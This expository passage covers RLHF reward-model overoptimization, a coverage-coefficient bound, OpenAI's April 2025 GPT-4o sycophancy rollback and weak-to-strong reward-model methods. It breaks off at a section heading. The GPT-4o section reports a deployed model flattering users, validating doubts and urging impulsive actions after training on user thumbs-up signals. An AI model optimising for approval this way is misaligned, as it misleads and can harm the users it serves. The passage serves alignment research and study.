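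Some methods train the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve from reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of gold scores. Correcting for response length didn't eliminate overoptimization and may have made it worse.

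The original experiment left out a formula for label count, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) supplied four years later in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, they found that the peak gold score rises in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. A 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted the data almost as well as √(log M), while a straight line fitted badly, so the steeply diminishing returns are better established than the exact formula.

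Their theory also indicates how far to optimise. If σ is the spread of gold scores and K is the permitted KL divergence, the gain over the original model can't exceed

σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

where p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the second quantity, the labels contain too little information to support further gains. The sensible limit on K therefore grows with the logarithm of the label count, and ten times as many labels raise it by only about 2.3.

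The theory assumes that the quality of each response is independent of every other, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside it. Real reward models are useful only because they generalise from labelled responses to unlabelled ones. The experiment also varied the number of prompts along with the number of labels. It used 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest dataset covered 2 prompts and the largest covered 1,000, and some of the improvement may come from the wider range of prompts. Aouad and colleagues leave human labels and actual policy training to future work.

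A developer can also collect new labels as training proceeds. Suppose reinforcement learning covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model trained on fresh labels before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances simply add up, each stage gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). The total over k stages is

d(α − β log d + β log k)

The extra βd log k is the benefit of relabelling. Gao and colleagues derived this from their curve without running the experiment. It must stop being accurate at some point, because it implies unlimited improvement as k grows.

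### The coverage coefficient

All of these curves come from particular experiments. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a general upper bound. It concerns the gap between how well a language model seems to do when a reward model scores a sample of its responses and how well it really does. Both measures subtract a penalty for KL divergence. The bound is a sum of three errors:

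gap ≤ sampling error + clipping error + reward shift error

The sampling error arises because any test uses a limited number of prompts and responses. For n prompts with k responses each, it is

(1 + 2λτ) × (√(log(4/δ)/2n) + √(log(4/δ)/2nk))

Here λ is the strength of the KL penalty, τ is a cut-off explained below, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Extra responses to the same prompts shrink only the second square root, so they can't make up for having too few prompts.

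Training software commonly estimates the KL divergence from individual responses and, because a few have extreme values, clips anything beyond ±τ. This causes the clipping error, which equals λ times the average amount cut off. Collecting more data doesn't remove this error. Raising τ reduces it but increases the sampling error.

The reward shift error is where the labels matter. It is C × ε, where ε is the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error on the distribution that supplied its labels. C is the coverage coefficient, which measures how poorly that distribution covers what the language model now produces:

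C = √(1 + χ²)

The χ² divergence also measures the difference between two distributions, giving great weight to cases that are rare in one and common in the other. We can also calculate C directly. For each kind of prompt and response, we divide its share of current use by its share of the labelled data. We then square these ratios, average them over the labelled data, and take the square root. If the two distributions are identical, every ratio is 1 and so is C.

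Suppose that 90% of the labelled responses are short and 10% are long, and that after training half of the responses are long. The ratios are 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, for short responses and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for long ones. The average of the squares is 0.9 × 0.31 + 0.1 × 25, or about 2.8, so C, its square root, is about 1.7. If ε is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average score could be wrong by up to 0.17. The error can come close to this limit. If the reward model scored short responses perfectly and overrated every long one by 0.32, ε would still be 0.1, and the average error after training would be 0.16.

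If only 1% of the labelled responses had been long, C would be about 5. If none had been long, C would be infinite and the bound would guarantee nothing.

The coefficient C grows quickly under best-of-n sampling, which Gao and colleagues studied. If the labelled responses come from the same model and prompts as the candidates, and no two scores tie, C is n/√(2n − 1). That is 2.3 for n = 10, 22 for n = 1,000 and 173 for n = 60,000. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the reward model has ε = 0.05, the bound exceeds the largest possible error, which is 1, by n = 1,000. The bound is consistent with the collapse in gold scores, but it is too loose to predict where they peak.

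Tang and colleagues also show that C is at most the product of two coefficients, one for the change in prompts and one for the change in responses. The separation is useful because new labels on users' actual prompts address the first change, while new labels on the current model's responses address the second.

The bound gives only a general guide to where to collect labels. More labels of the existing kind can reduce ε, and labels closer to what the model now produces can reduce C. Tang and colleagues say they derive no rule for dividing a budget between the two. A developer couldn't calculate the best split directly either, because ε measures error against the true reward, which preference labels don't reveal. Adding difficult new responses to the labelled data also lowers C but may raise ε, since the average then includes responses that the reward model scores badly.

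A large C shows that serious errors are possible, but they may not occur. For example, the reward model that Clymer and colleagues trained on Python problems did well on US history, even though C would be infinite there. C only compares two distributions, so it doesn't reflect anything the reward model might have learned that applies to both.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Companies that train deployed assistants have no gold score. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's shorter first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

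The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and it also included changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

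An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the user signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the user signal has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the candid answer scores 0.8 − 0.4w and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.3w. The candid answer scores higher when w is below about 29%. Above that, training favours the flattering answer, even though the scores from each signal have not changed. OpenAI has not published its real weights.

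The update generally looked good in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run the model on prepared sets of prompts, and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI says that their hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. No launch evaluation tracked it. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work wasn't yet part of the release process. The company released the update on the strength of the good results, despite the testers' unease.

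### What OpenAI stated and what is inferred

OpenAI calls its explanation of the cause an "early assessment" and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Neither post reports an experiment that removed the thumbs signal while keeping the other changes, so the signal's contribution is unknown. The posts also differ slightly about what was new. In the first, OpenAI describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of training and blames too much focus on short-term feedback. In the second, it says the update introduced the ratings as an additional reward signal.

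Neither post shows a reward rising while quality fell, so they don't establish that the episode is a real-world example of the curves above. The reward may have measured the wrong thing. If users tend to give a thumbs-up to agreement, a reward model that predicted their ratings perfectly would still favour sycophancy, and stopping training earlier would reduce the damage without correcting what the reward measures. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their experiment is that it leaves out this gap between labels and what people want, because its gold labels are correct by definition. OpenAI's remark that user feedback can favour agreeable responses fits this explanation better, although both problems may have been present.

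The A/B test also wasn't independent of the training. OpenAI lists thumbs ratings among the measures it uses in such tests, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not it has become more useful. OpenAI acknowledges that its A/B tests lacked the right signals for sycophancy, but doesn't point out this overlap with the training.

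Press reports go further than OpenAI's account and partly conflict with it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the winning version did well in A/B tests because users came back more often, and that the team responsible for the model's tone warned before the launch that it was too sycophantic. It also reports that the version OpenAI restored had its own problems with sycophancy. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) traces early signs of trouble to March, when people wrote to the company's leaders about extraordinary conversations in which they felt ChatGPT had understood them better than any person ever had. If so, the April update made an existing problem worse, and comparing each new version only with the previous one would have understated the problem.

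### Did the testing improve?

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the metrics looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, offer some users early access in return for feedback, and announce even subtle updates. In its first post, OpenAI had promised to revise how it collects feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily.

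Later releases did include sycophancy testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the safety document for a model released later in 2025, claims significant progress in reducing sycophancy. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, quotes its figures. On a fixed set of messages that could provoke sycophancy, where a lower score is better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the standard GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052. In early A/B tests on real conversations, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less among paying users.

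The second result is more informative because it comes from real use, whereas a developer can train a model to pass a fixed set of prompts. But both figures are OpenAI's own, and they don't show whether the new tests would have stopped the April update. According to the commentary, the improvement is welcome, but training against obvious flattery may eventually produce a subtler kind that users don't notice.

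In October 2025 OpenAI extended its tests to emotional reliance, one of the subjects it had left out of the release process in April. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts cut undesirable responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. Language models grade the responses in OpenAI's safety evaluations, so those results are only as reliable as the models' grading of conversations that even experts find difficult.

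## Weak-to-strong reward models moved to another preference dataset

A reward model trained on another model's labels may copy that model's mistakes and may also fail on responses unlike the labelled ones. Burns and colleagues studied the first problem in 2023, testing each model on the same kind of data it had learned from. In May 2026, Le and colleagues repeated the experiment but tested the models on a different dataset from the one used in training. On average, changing the dataset reduced accuracy far more than the mistakes in the labels did.

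### Reward modelling was the hard case in 2023

Burns and colleagues tested weak-to-strong training on models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. The tasks were 22 language benchmarks turned into yes-or-no questions, chess puzzles, and the comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting. On the language benchmarks, the largest students often closed more than half of the gap to the ceiling model (a PGR above 0.5). In chess, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were near each other in size. In reward modelling, it was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2, even when the two models were fairly close in size.

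Part of the problem was that the student imitated its supervisor. When a reward-model student was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before it had trained on every pair once. Stopping at the best point would have raised PGR by about 0.05, but finding that point requires gold labels.

The most useful remedy Burns and colleagues found for reward models was an extra training step before the weak labels. The student first learned to predict the text of the prompts and responses in the comparison data, ignoring which response people had preferred. This raised PGR by 0.1 to 0.2, and together with ideal stopping it brought PGR to between 0.3 and 0.4. Some of the responses came from people or stronger models, so the student may have learned something about good answers from them. Passing the labels up through models of intermediate size helped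 in chess but not in reward modelling. The paper left open why reward modelling did so much worse than the language benchmarks.

### The confidence loss

On the language benchmarks, the best remedy was a loss that lets the student hold on to its own opinion. It combines two terms:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, student's own hardened answer)

CE is cross-entropy, the loss given in the first section for labels that are probabilities. The method hardens the student's answer by setting its probability to 1 if it is above a threshold and to 0 otherwise. It adjusts the threshold for each batch so that half of the answers become 1. The weight α rises from 0 over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest.

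Training on a blend of the weak label and the hardened answer gives the same loss. Suppose the supervisor gives a probability of 0.3, while the student gives 0.8 and is above the threshold. With α = 0.5, the blended target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, and with α = 0.75, used for the larger model, it is 0.825. Ordinary training on the weak label would pull the student towards 0.3 and reverse its answer. The blended target preserves the student's answer and makes the larger model slightly more confident in it. The formula doesn't depend on whether that answer is correct, so it preserves confident mistakes in the same way as confident correct answers.

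With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. These results are for classification tasks, and Burns and colleagues point out that moving the threshold this way is practical only when there are few possible answers. Le and colleagues later tested confidence-based training on reward models.

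### Six datasets and two pairs of models

Le and colleagues chose three public datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. The table gives average lengths in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Dataset | Category | Where the labels come from | Length of preferred response | Preferred response is the longer one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | Helpful | People choosing one of two responses | 56 | 59% |
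| HelpSteer3 | Helpful | Graded preferences from several people | 389 | 56% |
| UltraFeedback | Helpful | GPT-4's ratings of several qualities | 275 | 56% |
| Anthropic Harmless | Harmless | People choosing one of two responses | 38 | 43% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless | Preferences for the safer response | 82 | 38% |
| RAIL | Harmless | Several responsible-AI criteria | 47 | 34% |

Le and colleagues treat all of these labels as gold, even UltraFeedback's, which came from another language model.

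The researchers split each source dataset's training data in half, with halves ranging from 3,931 pairs for RAIL to 57,698 for Anthropic Helpful. They trained the supervisor on the gold labels in one half, then used it to label the other half for the student. The supervisor labelled new pairs from the dataset it was trained on, unlike in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), where it labels data from an unfamiliar distribution. The researchers then tested both models, without further training, on the test sets of the source dataset and the other two datasets in its category.

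Meta's Llama-3.2-1B supervised Llama-3.1-8B, and Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B supervised Qwen3-8B. With six sources and two targets per source, these two pairs of models give 24 transfers. Every figure is an average over three training runs.

### Measuring what carries over

PGR compares the student with a ceiling model, but Le and colleagues add three measures that compare it directly with its supervisor, in percentage points of accuracy:

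- Raw gain is the student's accuracy minus the supervisor's on the source dataset.
- Absolute out-of-distribution gain is the same difference on a target dataset.
- Net transfer score is the out-of-distribution gain minus any accuracy that the student lost on the source, relative to its supervisor. If the student lost nothing there, the two numbers are equal.

In one example, the Llama models use HelpSteer3 as the source dataset and Anthropic Helpful as the target. The supervisor scores 74.03% on HelpSteer3 and 52.96% on Anthropic Helpful. A student trained with the confidence loss scores 71.91% on HelpSteer3 and 61.02% on Anthropic Helpful. Its raw gain is −2.12 and its out-of-distribution gain is +8.06, so its net transfer score is 8.06 − 2.12 = 5.94.

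The net score, 5.94 here, gives a point of accuracy on the source the same weight as a point on the target, but the right weights depend on how much of each kind of data the deployed model is used on. If a fifth of that data resembles HelpSteer3 and the rest resembles Anthropic Helpful, overall accuracy rises by 0.2 × (−2.12) + 0.8 × 8.06, or about 6 points. With the proportions reversed, it falls by about 0.1.

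A large gain can also come from a poor starting point. The supervisor's 52.96% is barely better than guessing. The student's 61.02% is still more than 11 points below the 72.64% that the same 8-billion-parameter model reaches when trained on Anthropic Helpful's own gold labels.

Measured by gain over their supervisors alone, the students transferred better than the title *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* suggests. In 22 of the 24 transfers, a student trained in the ordinary way ("naive" training) beat its supervisor on the new dataset. In the published figures, its average gain was 2.4 points there and 1.2 points on the source. But both models were much less accurate on the new dataset than a model trained for it. With Llama, naive training reached 75.74% accuracy on HelpSteer3, the source, and only 54.42% on Anthropic Helpful.

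### How PGR can exceed 1,000%

The weakness of PGR as a ratio shows up clearly with the Qwen models on PKU-SafeRLHF. The supervisor scores 87.97% and the ceiling model 88.05%. That gap of 0.08 points is about one of the 1,222 pairs in the test, and it's much smaller than the variation between training runs, which has a standard deviation of more than 0.4 points for each model. The confidence-trained student scores 89.20%, so

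PGR = (89.20 − 87.97) / (88.05 − 87.97) = 1.23 / 0.08 = 15.375, or 1,537.5%

One student scored 1.23 points higher than its supervisor and appears, by its PGR, to have closed the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model fifteen times over. That gap was only about one test pair, so if the ceiling model had got one more pair right, the student's PGR would have fallen by about half. On Anthropic Harmless, the same student scored 0.39 points lower than its supervisor.

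The problem is worse when the supervisor beats the ceiling model. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling model 59% and the student 58%, PGR is −2 / −1, or 200%, even though the student did worse than both. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) calls the measure invalid in such cases. Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Empowered and Aligned Weak Mastered Annotation for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, divide by the absolute value of the gap, which would give −200% here. This corrects the sign, but a tiny gap still produces a very large number.

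### SEAM

Li and colleagues propose a method called SEAM, which changes how the weak labels are produced. They object to letting the strong model overrule its supervisor whenever it is confident, because its confidence may reflect values that people don't share. In SEAM, the strong model supplies the reasoning and the weak model makes the decision.

1. The strong model picks a principle from a list of 11, such as objectivity or privacy protection, and analyses the two responses in its light.
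2. The method measures how unsure the strong model now is about which response is better. It uses entropy, which is 1 bit for a 50–50 split, 0.72 for 80–20 and 0 for certainty.
3. The strong model adds another principle and writes a new analysis. If it has become less sure, the search steps back and tries a different principle. A second failure at the same point ends the search.
4. The weak model reads the longest analysis that still reduced the uncertainty, and chooses the better response.
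5. The method throws away the half of the labels whose analyses reduced the uncertainty least.

The strong model's confidence still has a lot of influence here, since it determines which analysis the weak model reads and which labels survive.

Li and colleagues report that SEAM beat the alternatives on six preference datasets. In tests by Le and colleagues, it did badly on the dataset used for training, where the student scored below its supervisor in 10 of 12 cases, but it sometimes transferred to another dataset better than the other three methods. After training on HelpSteer3, the Llama student scored only 58.36% on HelpSteer3 but 62.91% on Anthropic Helpful, where it was the highest of the four methods. This may be because SEAM's labels reflect general principles more than the habits of one dataset's annotators. Li and colleagues also trained their student differently, having it choose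 between two responses as a written task, while Le and colleagues trained a reward model that scores each response separately.

### ANCHOR

Le and colleagues suspect that a pretrained model already has internal features that help it judge many kinds of response, and that training on one source replaces some of them with features that work only on that source. Their remedy, Representation Anchoring (ANCHOR), penalises the student for moving too far from where it started.

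For every token it reads, each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. ANCHOR keeps a frozen copy of the student from before training, runs both copies on the same prompt and response, and measures how far apart their hidden states are:

D(x, y) = (1 / nd) × Σ ‖h − h_ref‖²

Here h and h_ref are the hidden states of the student and the frozen copy for one token. The sum runs over the n tokens of response y, leaving out the prompt x, and d is the number of values in each hidden state. For a pair of responses a and b, the full loss is

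loss = weak-label loss + λ × (D(x, a) + D(x, b))

Suppose a response has two tokens and each hidden state has two values. The frozen copy gives (1, 2) and (0, 1), and the student gives (1.2, 2) and (0, 0.6). The squared distances are 0.04 and 0.16, so D = 0.20 / (2 × 2) = 0.05. The constant λ sets how much D counts relative to the weak labels. Training takes about 14% longer with the frozen copy, which is not needed afterwards.

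By default, the penalty applies to the last layer, whose output goes to the scoring layer. Le and colleagues also tried applying it halfway and three quarters of the way through the network. Applying it to the last layer gave higher accuracy in eight of nine comparisons, though often only slightly.

They tested λ at 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. The weakest penalty, 0.0001, was best or tied for best in all nine comparisons. They chose it using held-out HelpSteer3 pairs and kept it for every other dataset and for the Qwen models, so they didn't tune it to the targets. But since it was the smallest value they tested, a still weaker penalty might have worked better.

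*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) used an earlier form of this idea in reward models trained on gold labels. The method was motivated by the concern that a new scoring layer, which starts with random weights, distorts pretrained features as it learns. It keeps the original word-predicting layer and continues training it to generate text, so the hidden states have to stay useful for both writing and scoring but don't have to stay near any particular values.

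### How much ANCHOR helped

Le and colleagues count ANCHOR as best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with naive training, confidence-based training and SEAM. The 60 comparisons cover 12 raw gains, 24 out-of-distribution gains and 24 net transfer scores.

Seven of ANCHOR's 36 gains don't match the accuracies in the paper's appendix, and recounting this total from those accuracies gives 36 of 60. The total also counts the same transfers twice, once by out-of-distribution gain and once by net score. These are equal for ANCHOR in every transfer because its average accuracy on the source was never below its supervisor's, while the other methods often lose points on net score. Judged only by accuracy on the new dataset, ANCHOR was best in 11 of 24 transfers. Averaged over all 24, it was 0.92 points more accurate than naive training.

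ANCHOR's main strength is that it seldom loses performance on the source dataset. It did best there in 10 of 12 cases, whereas SEAM and the confidence loss often did worse on the source when they transferred better.

Any restraint on training might have a similar effect, so Le and colleagues compared ANCHOR with simpler restraints. The table shows the Llama models' gains over the supervisor with HelpSteer3 as the source dataset. The last row is for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer3's gold labels.

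| Method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive training | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| Confidence loss | −2.12 | 8.06 | 7.64 |
| SEAM | −15.67 | 9.95 | 6.25 |
| Keeping 75% of the weight changes from naive training | 1.38 | 4.12 | 5.32 |
| Stopping early, judged on held-back source pairs | 2.47 | 3.80 | 6.26 |
| A smaller LoRA (rank 8 instead of 16) | 1.49 | 2.86 | 6.14 |
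| L2-SP | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 |
| ANCHOR | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |
| Gold labels | 5.31 | 8.02 | 9.61 |

L2-SP penalises changes in the student's weights, while ANCHOR penalises changes in its hidden states. At the strength shown, L2-SP beat ANCHOR on UltraFeedback by more than a point but gained only half as much on Anthropic Helpful. All the simpler restraints transferred better than naive training here, so some of ANCHOR's advantage probably comes simply from restraining the student. This didn't carry over to Qwen. With HelpSteer3 as the source, keeping only part of the weight changes, stopping early and using a smaller LoRA each left the Qwen student below its supervisor on the source and both targets, while ANCHOR gained 0.33 points on the source and 4.69 on UltraFeedback. Le and colleagues tried L2-SP only with Llama and HelpSteer3.

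Burns and colleagues found no benefit from LoRA or stronger weight regularisation in their early trials, but they weren't testing on a different dataset, where these constraints seem to help most.

### Is drift really the cause?

ANCHOR's success doesn't prove the theory behind it. Le and colleagues compared the hidden states of trained Llama students with those of the original model. Naive and confidence-based training generally moved the hidden states further than ANCHOR did. But the strongest penalty, which kept them closest to the original, gave worse accuracy than the weakest one. The researchers conclude that some movement is necessary but too much is harmful.

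To see what the hidden states contain, Le and colleagues also froze three Llama students trained on HelpSteer3 and fitted a linear classifier to each one's hidden states, using gold HelpSteer3 labels. The classifier fitted to ANCHOR's hidden states was more accurate than the one fitted to those from naive training, by 4.12 points on HelpSteer3, 4.89 on Anthropic Helpful and 0.92 on UltraFeedback. The UltraFeedback figure fits the theory less well, because ANCHOR itself led naive training there by 3.13 points, and most of that lead must come from something this classifier didn't detect.

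*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that a student can learn a task from a weak supervisor while keeping its pretrained features for other tasks. If real reward models met those assumptions, ANCHOR would have less to repair. However, the theorem is about keeping skills for separate tasks, whereas the experiments test a reward model on nominally the same task with different data.

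The transfer from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful with the Qwen models is the hardest case for the drift theory. The supervisor scores 59.43% on the target, naive training 59.39% and ANCHOR only 56.82%. Changing the penalty's strength or moving it to the middle layers didn't bring ANCHOR up to the supervisor's level. Better labels wouldn't have done so either, because Qwen3-8B trained on gold HelpSteer3 labels scores 58.40%, below the much smaller supervisor.

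SEAM's student reached 67.63% on this transfer, close to the 71.31% that Qwen3-8B achieves with gold labels from Anthropic Helpful itself. So the model could judge these responses fairly well, and learning HelpSteer3's preferences apparently interfered with this. But SEAM's student also lost 11.59 points on HelpSteer3.

### Separating the shift from the weak labels

Le and colleagues also estimate how much accuracy students lose on a new dataset because their labels are weak, and how much because the labels come from a different dataset. This requires a different ceiling from the one in PGR, which is trained on gold labels from the source dataset. They use a strong model trained on gold labels from the target dataset, which the student has never seen.

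The student's shortfall then has two parts:

- The gold-transfer gap is the accuracy on the target of a strong model trained on the target's gold labels, minus that of a strong model trained on the source's gold labels.
- The weak-supervision gap is the accuracy on the target of the model trained on the source's gold labels, minus that of the student trained on weak labels.

For Llama, moving from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful, accuracy is 72.64% with the target's gold labels, 60.98% with the source's gold labels and 54.42% with naive training on weak labels. Of the total shortfall of 18.22 points, 11.66 would remain if every HelpSteer3 label were gold, and the weak labels account for the other 6.56.

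Averaged over the 24 transfers, naive training falls short by 6.37 points, of which 5.22 come from the gold-transfer gap and 1.15 from the weak labels. So more than four fifths of the shortfall would remain even if a developer replaced all the supervisor's labels with gold ones. The corresponding shortfall on the source datasets is 1.01 points.

| Method | Shortfall on new datasets | Part due to weak labels |
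|---|---|---|
| Naive training | 6.37 | 1.15 |
| Confidence loss | 6.27 | 1.05 |
| SEAM | 8.05 | 2.83 |
| ANCHOR | 5.45 | 0.23 |

The gold-transfer gap is 5.22 for every method because the calculation uses the same gold-trained models each time. ANCHOR's 0.23 is therefore hard to interpret, since it compares an anchored student with a gold-trained model that apparently had no anchoring. If anchoring also helps a model trained on gold labels, the true gap caused by weak labels under ANCHOR is larger than 0.23, and the method has improved transfer in general instead of cancelling out the supervisor's mistakes.

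For naive training, the weak-supervision gap ranges from −1.85 to 6.56 points, and in 9 of the 24 transfers the student trained on weak labels did better than the one trained on gold labels. The gold-transfer gap averages 8.4 points for the helpfulness datasets and 2.0 for the harmlessness datasets. The harmlessness average is low largely because of PKU-SafeRLHF, where models trained on the target dataset did worse than models trained on other datasets. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scores 89.28% on the PKU-SafeRLHF test set after training on that dataset's gold labels, and 96.48% after training on RAIL's. The gap is negative in all four transfers into PKU-SafeRLHF. Without them, the average over the remaining 20 would be about 7.4 points, so changing datasets probably lowers accuracy by more than the overall average of 5.22.

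Some of that drop in performance may come from different labelling standards rather than a failure to generalise. The human labels in Anthropic Helpful and the GPT-4 ratings behind UltraFeedback may differ on which of two responses is better. If so, a reward model that had learned one standard perfectly would still score lower on the other dataset, and no training method could prevent this without some information about the new standard.

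Le and colleagues don't try to separate such disagreements from changes in the prompts or the responses. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) tests prompt changes and response changes separately. One test moves from the TL;DR summarisation dataset to news articles, and the other replaces UltraFeedback's responses with new ones from LLaMA3-8B. A weak-to-strong experiment built the same way could show whether ANCHOR helps with unfamiliar prompts, unfamiliar responses or both.

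### From choosing between pairs to choosing an answer

Nearly all of these results are accuracies on fixed pairs. Le and colleagues ran one test closer to real use, in which a Llama reward model picks the best of four responses to an UltraFeedback prompt. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. After training on HelpSteer3, the naive student was right 45.17% of the time, the confidence-trained student 47.09% and the ANCHOR student 48.86%. After training on Anthropic Helpful, ANCHOR led naive training by only about one percentage point (45.24% against 44.18%).

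Choosing among four responses is far weaker optimisation against a reward model than the optimisation that made gold scores fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments. In 2023, Burns and colleagues listed whether weak-to-strong reward models still work under reinforcement learning as an open problem, and Le and colleagues also leave it to future work.

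## Weak supervisors labelling unfamiliar data

In the experiments by Le and colleagues, each supervisor labelled new pairs from the dataset it had learned from, and the distribution shifted only after the student was trained. ANCHOR addresses this later shift. A shift can also come earlier, when a supervisor that learned from gold labels on one distribution must label another. Its mistakes on the unfamiliar data then enter the student's training set, and the student may do badly even on the distribution it was trained on.

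In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who is used to one type of scan and misreads images from a different machine. A hospital that trained a diagnostic model on this radiologist's labels for the new images would be teaching the model the same mistakes.

### Corrupted photographs

Jeon and colleagues measured this effect using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and ImageNet-C, which adds 19 types of corruption such as blur, fog and digital noise. The supervisor, an old image classifier called AlexNet trained on clean photographs, labelled corrupted ones for a stronger pretrained student, DINO ResNet50. The student closed about 74% of the gap between its supervisor and the ceiling model on clean photographs, but did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 corruptions.

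The figure of 11 comes from averaging two versions of the experiment. PGR was negative on 6 corruptions with AlexNet as downloaded and on 14 with its final layer retrained. Some of these losses are tiny, and for fog the published accuracies put the retrained AlexNet's student slightly ahead of its supervisor. The collapse in gains is clearer than the exact count, since PGR was below 10% on 16 of the 19 corruptions even in the more favourable version.

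AlexNet's labels were often very inaccurate. Under impulse noise, which scatters bright and dark specks over the picture, AlexNet was right about 4% of the time, while the ceiling model reached 37% accuracy.

### How RAVEN weighs its supervisors

Supervisors that do equally well on familiar data can differ widely on unfamiliar data. Jeon and colleagues trained several copies of each supervisor from different random seeds. On held-out source data, the copies' accuracies were within about two percentage points of each other. On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, the standard deviation of their accuracies was 6.6 points. Testing on source data therefore can't show which supervisor to trust on unfamiliar data.

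Their method, Robust AdaptiVe wEightiNg (RAVEN), has the student work this out during training.

1. Train several weak supervisors, usually three, on the source's gold labels, each from a different random seed.
2. Have all of them label the same unfamiliar examples with probabilities.
3. As a warm-up, train the student only on examples where every supervisor gives the same answer, and count the supervisors equally.
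4. Then bring in all the examples. For each batch, average the supervisors' labels using their current weights, and move the student a small step towards the result.
5. Shift weight towards the supervisors whose labels best match the student's predictions, and rescale the weights to sum to 1. Alternate between steps 4 and 5.

Suppose three supervisors give probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 that a scan shows a tumour. With equal weights, the combined label is 0.63. Each supervisor's loss is the cross-entropy from the first section, with the supervisor's probability as the label and the student's as the prediction. If the student gives a probability of 0.85, the three losses are 0.34, 0.51 and 1.55. RAVEN reduces each supervisor's weight in proportion to its loss. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become about 0.39, 0.37 and 0.23 after rescaling, and the combined label rises to 0.70. The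 weights change much more slowly in the paper, which uses step sizes of 0.001 or less and a whole batch for each step.

The loss is lowest for a supervisor that is completely certain of the answer the student favours, so an overconfident supervisor can receive more weight than a more cautious one that gives the same answers.

### Why the student needs a warm-up

RAVEN uses the student's predictions to weight its supervisors, but at the start of training those predictions are arbitrary. If the student had started by giving the tumour a probability of 0.3, the third supervisor would have had the lowest loss (0.53, against 1.12 and 1.03) and gained weight. The student would then have trained on labels closer to its own initial prediction, which would have reinforced that prediction while the student learned little. The warm-up makes the student's predictions a better basis for weighting the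 supervisors.

Jeon and colleagues tested this on three image datasets with natural shifts: the wildlife cameras, tissue slides from a new hospital, and satellite images from a different period. The table shows average accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weak supervisors | 45.6% |
| Student, equal weights, no warm-up | 49.8% |
| Student, equal weights after a warm-up | 50.5% |
| Student, adaptive weights, no warm-up | 51.4% |
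| Student, adaptive weights during and after the warm-up | 50.9% |
| RAVEN | 52.0% |
| Student, gold labels | 84.1% |

The warm-up added only 0.6 points to adaptive weighting, and RAVEN did slightly better without it on the satellite images. Adapting the weights during the warm-up worked less well than having no warm-up. This may be because the supervisors all give the same answer on the warm-up examples and differ only in confidence, so the early weights can only favour the more confident supervisors. Even with the full method, the student closed only about 16% of the gap to gold labels.

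### When supervisors agree on a mistake

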